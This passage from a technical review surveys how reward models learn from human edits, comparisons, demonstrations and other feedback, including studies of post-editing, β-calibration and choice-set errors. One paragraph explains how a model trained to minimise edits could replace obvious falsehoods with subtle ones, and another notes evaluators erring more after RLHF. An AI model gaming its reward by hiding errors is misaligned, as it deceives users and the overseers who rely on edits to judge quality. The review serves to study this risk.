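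Liu and colleagues suggest that editors overlook errors in human translations because the phrasing is familiar, while unfamiliar machine phrasing makes errors stand out. They didn't test this explanation. In Chinese-to-English translation, editors also changed more of the best machine drafts (70.6%) than of the human ones (47.5%), but the human drafts in that language pair were slightly better, so some of the extra edits may have been justified.

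The quality of the draft also affected the final text. Editing narrowed the gap between GPT-4's translations and the mid-ranked system's from 3.15 penalty points to 0.85. The edited GPT-4 translations were better than the human translator's and cost about 60% as much, though the cost figure is the researchers' assumption about typical prices.

### What unchanged text means

*DivEMT* (2022), a study of translators editing machine output, labels the sentences they left unedited as "error-less". But an unedited sentence looks the same whether the editor left it alone because it was right or because they were tired, missed the error, lacked the knowledge to recognise it, or had been told to change as little as possible.

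Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, checked how many machine translation errors human editors left uncorrected. Three commercial systems translated abstracts of language-technology papers into French. Sixteen experts in the field, often working on abstracts of their own papers, and four people with a background in translation or linguistics edited the translations. In the 24 texts that the researchers annotated for both groups, the translators left 131 machine errors untouched (about 37% of the errors in the drafts) and the experts left 68 (about 19%).

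Minder and colleagues suggest that translators either follow the profession's advice to make only necessary changes or lack the specialist knowledge to spot some errors. The advice could explain why they left minor blemishes, but not why their versions contained more wrong technical terms than the experts' did (2.6 per text against 1.6), since those terms needed changing. But the experts also introduced errors into 33 passages that the machine had translated correctly, compared with 26 for the translators.

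Doctors face the same problem when they check clinical notes that software drafted from recorded consultations. *For the Record*, a review of such software, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to catch, as they are when people read one summary at a time.

The three ways of learning from edits treat an untouched draft differently. Imitation trains the model to reproduce it, including any errors. DPO learns nothing from it because the draft and the final text are identical and cancel out. A cost-based method assigns it a cost of zero, as if it were perfect.

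Treating unedited text as approved can also reward a model for making its errors harder to notice. Suppose correcting a false claim means changing five words. If half of editors notice the error and fix it, the average edit is 2.5 words. If only one in ten does, the average is 0.5 words. A model trained to reduce editing can therefore cut the average by 80% by replacing an obvious falsehood with a subtle one, without becoming more accurate.

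### Guessing a user's preferences from edits

People who edit an assistant's drafts often make the same kinds of change each time. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, developed a method called CIPHER that describes those changes in words and leaves the language model itself untouched:

1. When the user supplies a new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones and combines the preferences it inferred from them, such as "bullet points" or "informal tone".
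2. The language model writes a draft with this description in its prompt.
3. The user edits the draft.
4. If the edit is longer than a set threshold, the model writes a new description that would explain it. Otherwise CIPHER stores the description it had just used.

The last step treats little or no editing as confirmation that the guess was right. It also assumes that the edits come from a hidden preference and that a draft satisfying that preference will need very few edits.

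GPT-4 played the user, with a different hidden preference for each type of document. When asked to edit a draft, it always changed something, even if the draft already met the preference, much like the translators who left only three sentences unchanged. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 first decide whether the draft needed changes. An unedited draft then always meant that the simulated user was satisfied, so the experiment could not test what happens when a real user leaves a draft unedited because they are tired or missed something.

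Over 200 documents, CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning. Editing was still about five times as high as when the model was given the true preferences. Applying one inferred preference to every type of document produced worse summaries than no learning.

Gao and colleagues also ran two small checks with people. In the first, seven people judged 15 pairs of summaries. In 73.3% of pairs, the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to one from a method that showed the model past edits. In the second, three other people edited summaries to match assigned preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% when the model knew the preference. Both groups were following someone else's preferences, so neither check shows how well CIPHER would learn a user's own.

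### Rewards from professional writers' edits

Real edits are available for creative writing. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 writers with formal training made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They could rewrite any phrase, and they labeled each edit with one of seven reasons, such as cliché or unnecessary exposition. They then scored the original and their edited version of each paragraph from 1 to 10. The researchers intended the scores partly to help the writers see how much they had improved the text, so the scores aren't an independent measure of quality.

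A follow-up paper, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), trained reward models on 1,000 pairs from an enlarged version of this collection. The best model learned both from the scores and from the assumption that the edited paragraph was better. The table shows how often this model chose the text that people had judged better, in five sets of human judgments. For comparison, the table includes a commercial detector that only estimates whether AI wrote a text.

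| Texts compared | Reward model | AI detector |
|---|---|---|
| Human against AI writing | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Long creative texts | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Two human writers | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% |

Part of the reward model's average comes from pairs that a developer could rank just by spotting AI text. The model has learned more than that, since it also did better than chance on pairs by two human writers. Its near-random result on Chatbot Arena may mean those votes are noisy, or that the public and professionals prefer different writing.

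To test the reward on new text, the researchers had a model produce 20 edited versions of each draft. Nine professional writers then ranked three texts: the draft, the version with the highest reward, and a version picked at random from the others that scored at least as well as the draft. The highest-reward version had the best average rank, 1.58, against 2.09 for the random version and 2.26 for the draft. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when their rewards differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

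The reward also rose by a median of 0.2 with each successive edit by a professional, although the model was trained only on unedited and fully edited paragraphs. The model may detect small improvements. But every edited paragraph in the training data is labelled as better than its draft, so the model may also reward changes that professionals habitually make, whether or not they help.

The edits gave the model little information about what excellent writing looks like, because even a skilled editor's changes to an AI paragraph don't show what the editor would have written from scratch. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model trained only on edited AI paragraphs can't fully reward better human writing. Before using their reward model to compare language models with good authors, they added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each with a score of 10, and 80 published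 paragraphs by creative-writing students, each with a score of 7.5.

### Imitation, preference and cost compared

Misra and colleagues worked out when each use of an edit should succeed, under two assumptions about users. The main one is

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}$$

Here $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that a user changes draft $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi_\star$ is the ideal policy. If the ideal policy is three times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, users are three times as likely to change $y$ into $y'$ as to change $y'$ into $y$. Users can sometimes make a draft worse, as long as they are more likely to make the reverse edit, in the proportion the ideal policy sets. The other assumption is that users have a probability of at least $\gamma > 0$ of turning any draft directly into the best answer.

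Under these assumptions, the gap between the edited texts and the ideal is at most $1 - \gamma$ times the gap for the drafts. With $\gamma = 0.2$, edited texts may still be 80% as far from the ideal as the drafts were, and a model that imitates them perfectly will be just as far from it as they are. Editors who stay close to the draft have a low $\gamma$, so collecting more of their edits wouldn't close the gap. DPO doesn't have this limit, because it learns the direction of the change, but its data must cover the kinds of answer the policy might give. Learning from cost works best when the cost is easy to predict and the starting model already writes good answers some of the time.

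The theory defines the ideal policy as one that needs little editing while staying close to the starting model. An error that no user corrects therefore doesn't count against the policy, and none of the three methods trains the policy to remove it.

In the experiments, a language model again played the user. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy every item in a hidden list of preferences, while a "weak" user edited for only some of the items, picked at random each time. Each trained model then wrote for the strong user. The table shows how much editing its drafts needed on average, relative to their length.

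| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, imitation did worse when the edits were incomplete, and on summaries it lost almost all its benefit. DPO was less sensitive to the type of user, but on summaries it did worse than no training when it learned from the strong user's edits. DPO-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers trimmed the repetition, but it may still have affected the results. Using both losses worked best for summaries, though not for emails. Misra and colleagues also tried switching between the trained models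 according to how much the user edited, which avoided the worst results but wasn't always the best choice. They did not test learning from cost because it was difficult to implement.

The weak user is easier to learn from than an anchored person. It skips preferences at random, so each one still appears in many of its edits, and a learner with enough data can piece together the whole list. But a translator who doesn't know a technical term will leave the same error in every draft, so collecting more of their edits won't correct it.

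## Learners that estimate how error-prone each format is

More data won't correct a bias, but a learner can at least avoid giving its data too much weight. One way is to give each format its own rationality coefficient β, so that responses count for less in formats where people often make mistakes. This works well against noise and some biases, but not against other biases.

### The cost of assuming too few mistakes

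Suppose one option is worth one unit more than another, and a person picks the worse one. Under the true reward, the choice formula gives this slip a probability of

$$P(\text{slip}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta)}$$

With β = 0.1, this is about 0.48, so the slip is only weak evidence against the true reward. With β = 10, it is about 0.00005, so the learner nearly rules out the true reward because of one click.

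More answers don't necessarily fix the problem. Suppose the same person answers the question ten times and gets it right seven times, about what we would expect if their real β were 1. The learner is choosing between the true reward and one that makes both options equally good, which would make each answer random, with equal odds for either option.

| β the learner assumes | Probability of one slip under the true reward | Odds after seven right answers and three slips |
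|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 1.2 to 1 for the true reward |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.2 to 1 for the true reward |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 10 billion to 1 against it |

With β = 10, the learner infers that the person doesn't care which option they get, and a hundred answers in the same proportion would make it even more certain. With β = 0.1, its estimate moves in the right direction, but slowly.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulations. The simulated person moved around a ten-by-ten grid of coloured squares, and the learner had to work out what each colour was worth. When the person erred often, a learner that assumed β = 1 did much worse than one given the real β. When the person was more reliable than the learner assumed, the learner behaved about as well as one given the real β, although it estimated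 the colour values less accurately.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low when β can't be estimated well. They also offer a proof that a low guess is safe with a person who never errs, arguing that the true reward still fits that person's choices best. This doesn't hold in general, because for any finite β, a reward that exaggerates the gap between the chosen option and the rest fits a perfect choice better than the true reward does. Their simulations support the advice more strongly than the proof does.

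### Fitting β separately for each format

A learner can estimate β by watching people respond when it already knows the reward. Ghosal and colleagues gave the simulated person a known reward $r'$, collected choices $c_i$ from choice sets $C_i$, and took the value that made those choices most likely:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \sum_i \log P(c_i \mid r', C_i, \beta)$$

If someone picks the better of two options in 18 of 20 tries, and the options differ in value by one unit, the fitted β is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. MIND MELD also calibrates on tasks with known answers, but it estimates the direction of each person's labeling errors, whereas a fitted β measures only how unreliable the labels are.

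The researchers estimated β for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which the person halts the robot partway along its route. They used five responses to each of four known rewards, then five more to learn an unknown reward. When the errors were purely random, the fitted learner did about as well as one that knew the real β.

They then gave the simulated person biases that the choice formula can't describe. A short-sighted person undervalued later rewards. A person drawn to extremes judged a route largely by its best moment. An optimist overestimated the chance that a move would turn out well. For demonstrations, fitting β generally helped with the first two biases but made no difference for the optimist.

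One test combined two biases, short-sightedness and attention to extremes. The learner that assumed β = 1 lost 37% of the possible improvement over random behaviour, the fitted learner lost 11%, and a learner with an exact model of the biases lost 5%. The fitted β made the learner less sure of misleading demonstrations but didn't reverse either bias. Enough accurate information remained for the learner to do reasonably well.

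Ghosal and colleagues examined why fitting sometimes failed. For the optimist, the best β varied a good deal between rewards, so a value fitted on known rewards didn't carry over to the unknown one. Under strong optimism or pessimism, no reward in the choice formula reproduced the person's behaviour well. Under extreme short-sightedness, many rewards reproduced it about equally well, so the learner couldn't identify the true one. A stable β and a good fit therefore don't guarantee that the learner has found the right reward.

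A bias may also affect one format but not another. Someone with false beliefs about how a robot moves will plan poor demonstrations, but those beliefs don't matter when the person compares two routes the robot has already completed.

#### When comparisons teach more than demonstrations

Even at the same β, the formats lose information at different rates as people become less reliable. A demonstrator chooses from everything they could do, and most of those options may reveal little.

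A learner wants to find out whether a person likes or dislikes red squares. Of 100 possible routes, one is all red, one avoids red, and 98 cross a little red. A person who likes red values the all-red route at 1, the red-free route at −1 and the others at about 0. With β = 5, they demonstrate the all-red route about 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, only 2% of their demonstrations are of the all-red or red-free route, the two that reveal their preference. In a comparison, the learner can ask the person to choose between those two routes, so even a careless answer provides some information.

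But the learner has to know to ask about red. If the person cares only about blue, comparing red routes reveals nothing useful, while a competent demonstration would reveal the preference for blue without anyone asking. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people made few errors, and less informative when they made many. The common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons is therefore a poor rule for people who demonstrate badly.

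When the learner chooses the format itself, β affects both which question it asks and how it interprets the answer. In one simulation, the real β was 10 for comparisons, 1 for emergency stops and 0.1 for demonstrations, while the learner assumed 1 for all three. Using the right values to choose questions mattered greatly because the learner had underrated comparisons. When the learner instead assumed 10 for every format, but people were much less reliable than that and demonstrations were the most reliable format, using the right values to interpret answers mattered more. A low guess is therefore less safe when the learner picks its own questions.

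#### Seven people and a sliding dot

Ghosal and colleagues tested this with seven people, aged 21 to 58, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The screen showed what every colour was worth. To demonstrate, they used the arrow keys to steer a dot that moved six steps a second and kept going in its last direction if they didn't press a key in time. They had unlimited time for comparisons and could see how long each route spent on each colour.

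The researchers fitted β on four of each person's five rewards and tested it on the fifth. The fitted β worked better than β = 1 for demonstrations (p = .02) and when the learner chose between the formats (p = .0001), but not for comparisons (p = .34), which people answered almost perfectly. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they aren't independent. The study shows that a learner benefits from knowing when demonstrations are worse, but not that they generally are, because the researchers deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery.

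Calibration is harder outside the laboratory because it requires people to act on a reward someone else has given them. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a learner could in principle estimate β and an unknown reward together.

### Options the person did not have

A learner with the right β can still go wrong if it misjudges the choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also stocks a cheap, plain pack with more peanuts.

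Suppose a robot with β = 1 considers two rewards, one for a thrifty shopper who values the plain pack one unit more and one for a showy shopper who values the flashy pack one unit more. If the robot believes that the shopper saw both packs, buying the flashy one gives odds of 2.7 to 1 that they like flashy packaging. But the shopper's real choice set held only that pack. Both rewards then give the purchase a probability of 1, so it is no evidence of what they like. As with the driver's lane changes, more trips of the same kind would only make the robot more confident in its mistaken inference. An annotator who reads only one of two answers before clicking would mislead a reward model in the same way.

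The researchers simulated several versions of the mistake on grids with patches of lava, running 24 trials of each. They measured regret, here the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real choice set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| What the robot assumed | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many options | Yes | −0.04 |
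| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many options | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The figures in the top two rows mirror each other. If the person's actual options and the robot's assumed options are swapped, a case where the robot assumes too few becomes one where it assumes too many, and the person makes the same choice either way. The paper proves that if both mistakes are equally likely, their effects cancel and the average regret is zero, though any single case can still do harm. Assuming extra options may help because the robot concludes that the person's choice is better than all of them, which is true when the person had the best option.

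In the bottom row, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's assumed set. One simulated person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot's assumed set included shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that the person preferred long routes through lava. A few failures like this account for the high average regret. The worst regret was 24.7, while the median was 0 for every type of mistake.

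Given these results, the researchers suggest that robots assume a large choice set, which makes the helpful case more likely and the disastrous one less likely. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the opposite advice. In its example, a person wants a robot arm to carry coffee upright but can't control the arm well enough to avoid spilling at least three-quarters of the cup. A robot that assumes this person could have shown it any movement infers that they wanted the coffee spilled.

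Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, at worst, a robot that overestimates people's abilities becomes certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them learns nothing. Their method therefore compares a demonstration only with noisier and simpler versions of itself. In the coffee example those versions spill more, so the robot correctly infers that the person was trying to hold the cup upright. Waiting for people to reveal their limits would take too long, because they are trying to do their best. If a person with a β of 5 can either tilt the cup or flip it over, the chance that they flip it even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

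The papers' advice conflicts partly because one mostly reports averages over randomly drawn choice sets, while the other's advice is meant to avoid the worst case. The better assumption also depends on the user. Assuming many options suits a skilled operator who could have shown the best behaviour, and assuming few suits somebody whose controls or physical abilities limit them. Assuming too many options tended to make the robot less confident in one paper's lava simulations, but in the other paper Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it makes a robot overconfident. Their proof assumes that people always pick their best available option and that the robot knows this, which may explain the difference.

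### The same noise in six formats

Metz and colleagues instead added noise of a comparable size to every format and measured the damage. They simulated six formats: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (scores for groups of similar situations and actions) and comparisons between descriptions. They generated 10,000 items of feedback per format for each of ten environments. Unlike with a rationality coefficient, a higher value of their noise setting, which they call β, means more mistakes.

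The noise most damaged the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons, but its effects on the trained policies were less consistent. Moderate noise sometimes improved performance, particularly with corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences between similar behaviours.

The noise was comparable in size but not necessarily in kind. Metz and colleagues added noise to the underlying rewards before deriving the comparisons, so most wrong answers were between options with similar rewards. They acknowledge that this may understate human error, which includes misclicks and misunderstandings. For demonstrations, they altered recorded positions and actions without replaying the task, so an altered action didn't affect what came after it, whereas a person who oversteers then has to recover. The ranking of formats therefore may not hold for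 people, whose errors also include biases.

How closely the learned reward matched the true one didn't predict how well the policy would perform. One explanation is that a reward can lead to good behaviour without reproducing the true scores. A reward model trained on demonstrations learns to score the expert's behaviour above random movement. Its scores may be wrong about how much better one mediocre attempt is than another, but a policy that moves steadily towards the expert's behaviour will still end up performing well. A policy can also do badly under a closely matching reward, because Metz and colleagues measured the match only on recorded behaviour. Training pushes a policy towards the highest-scoring behaviour, which may be far from those recordings, and the learned rewards are reliable only near them. They didn't test either explanation separately.

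### Combining formats

If formats fail in different ways, combining them should help. Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of all six reward models. This matched the best single format on a running task, but did no better than the average single format on a walking task. In a preliminary experiment on an earlier version of the running task, corrections were the weakest format, and every pair of formats that excluded them did better than either format alone. This suggests that including a weak format can make the average worse.

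They also tried giving less weight to whichever reward model was less certain, measuring certainty by how much several versions of the model agreed. This can detect a shortage of data or inconsistent labels, but not a shared bias. If annotators reliably favour long answers, every version learns to favour them too, so the versions agree and the model is rated as certain despite the bias.

Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trained a single reward model on three formats. For each demonstration or correction, the robot generates slightly distorted versions and learns to score the person's version above them. It also learns to score a corrected movement above the original, and rankings supply pairs directly. Training then minimises the sum of the three losses:

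$$L = L_{\text{demonstrations}} + L_{\text{corrections}} + L_{\text{comparisons}}$$

The number of pairs generated for each format determines that format's weight. Mehta and Losey weighted the formats equally and did not fit a β for any of them.

In the first simulation, 15 simulated people taught a robot arm to carry coffee, either close to a table or without passing over a laptop. Each method received six pieces of feedback. Combining two pieces of each format worked better than every version that used only one or two formats (p < .05), and about as well as an older method that was given the relevant task features at the start.

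Timing may explain part of this, because corrections responded to the robot's latest attempt, whereas the demonstrations all came before it had learned anything. Versions with corrections alone, or with corrections and demonstrations, were the next best. The simulated people also followed the same reward in every format, so the result doesn't show what happens when formats conflict. For the driver who wants a longer gap as a passenger, the distorted versions of the drive include longer gaps, which the model learns to score lower. Comparisons could teach it the opposite, and equal weights offer no principled way to resolve the conflict.

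### Choosing where to teach

The choice of format can matter less than the setting in which people give feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, which found that comparisons narrow the possible rewards most when feedback is unlimited, also proves that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward uncertain. Each error-free response rules out every set of weights $w$ that fails

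$$w \cdot (\Phi(\xi^+) - \Phi(\xi^-)) \geq 0$$

where $\Phi$ lists the features of a behaviour, $\xi^+$ is the preferred behaviour and $\xi^-$ the rejected one. If every route through a building crosses the same amount of carpet, carpet cancels out of the subtraction, and no response in any format can reveal whether the person minds it. The robot arms that learned from demonstrations in a single layout had a milder form of this problem.

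HSCOT first picks a small set of environments that together expose all the available distinctions, then picks the feedback to give in each. The researchers tested it on two families of 50 small grid worlds, reserving ten from each family for the final test. Robots taught this way lost almost no reward in the reserved worlds, while robots taught with the same amount of randomly chosen feedback usually did worse.

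When queries are chosen at random, emergency stops work better than comparisons in a world with lava, even though in theory they constrain the reward least. People stop a robot just as it is about to enter lava, whereas two randomly chosen routes rarely differ in how much lava they touch. A format's theoretical advantage is therefore of little use if the queries are poorly chosen.

HSCOT needs a teacher who knows the exact reward and never makes a mistake, and the researchers leave noisy human feedback to future work. This limitation matters most for demonstrations. They were the most informative format per response when feedback was scarce, but Ghosal and colleagues found that they lose that advantage when people err often.

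In *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, Larian, Belsare and colleagues compared two tests for whether a robot has had enough feedback. One measures how uncertain the robot is about the reward. The other draws many plausible rewards from the robot's beliefs and checks that its policy would do nearly as well as possible under most of them. The second test was more reliable across the formats. A robot can be uncertain exactly how much somebody dislikes lava and still have enough information to walk round it. But both tests rely on the robot's beliefs, so a robot that overestimates β could pass either one too early.

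### What a single β leaves out

The choice formula depends only on β multiplied by the reward. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a learner can't estimate β from people's choices unless something else fixes the scale of the reward. Ghosal and colleagues fixed the scale by supplying a known reward. When two formats share one unknown reward, a learner can at best estimate how reliable each is relative to the other.

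A learner that uses a single β also treats all questions with the same reward gap as equally hard. Suppose annotators compare answers that differ in quality by one unit. They pick the better answer 95% of the time when the two are equally long, but only 40% of the time when the worse one is longer. If half the questions are of each type, the overall success rate is 67.5% and the fitted β is 0.73. The learner then gives the annotators' choices too little weight on the equal-length questions, where a β of 2.9 would fit, and too much on the others, where no positive β fits because most of the choices are wrong.

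Reliability can also change during training. Wen's evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF than before it, so a β fitted to their earlier judgments would have been too high for the later ones.

To represent the direction of an error, the formula needs another term. For the preference for length, it could be

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,(r_A - r_B) - b\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)\right)}$$

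where $\ell$ is an answer's length and $b$ is the pull of length on the annotator. If the longer answers in the example are one unit longer, β = 2.9 and $b$ = 3.3 reproduce both success rates, and the learner can subtract the effect of length without discounting everything else the annotators said.

But researchers can't tell from choices alone whether $b$ is a mistake. Annotators who value longer answers for good reason would make the same choices, and then the effect of length belongs in the reward. To tell a mistake from a real preference, researchers need evidence from outside the comparisons, such as answers whose quality they already know.
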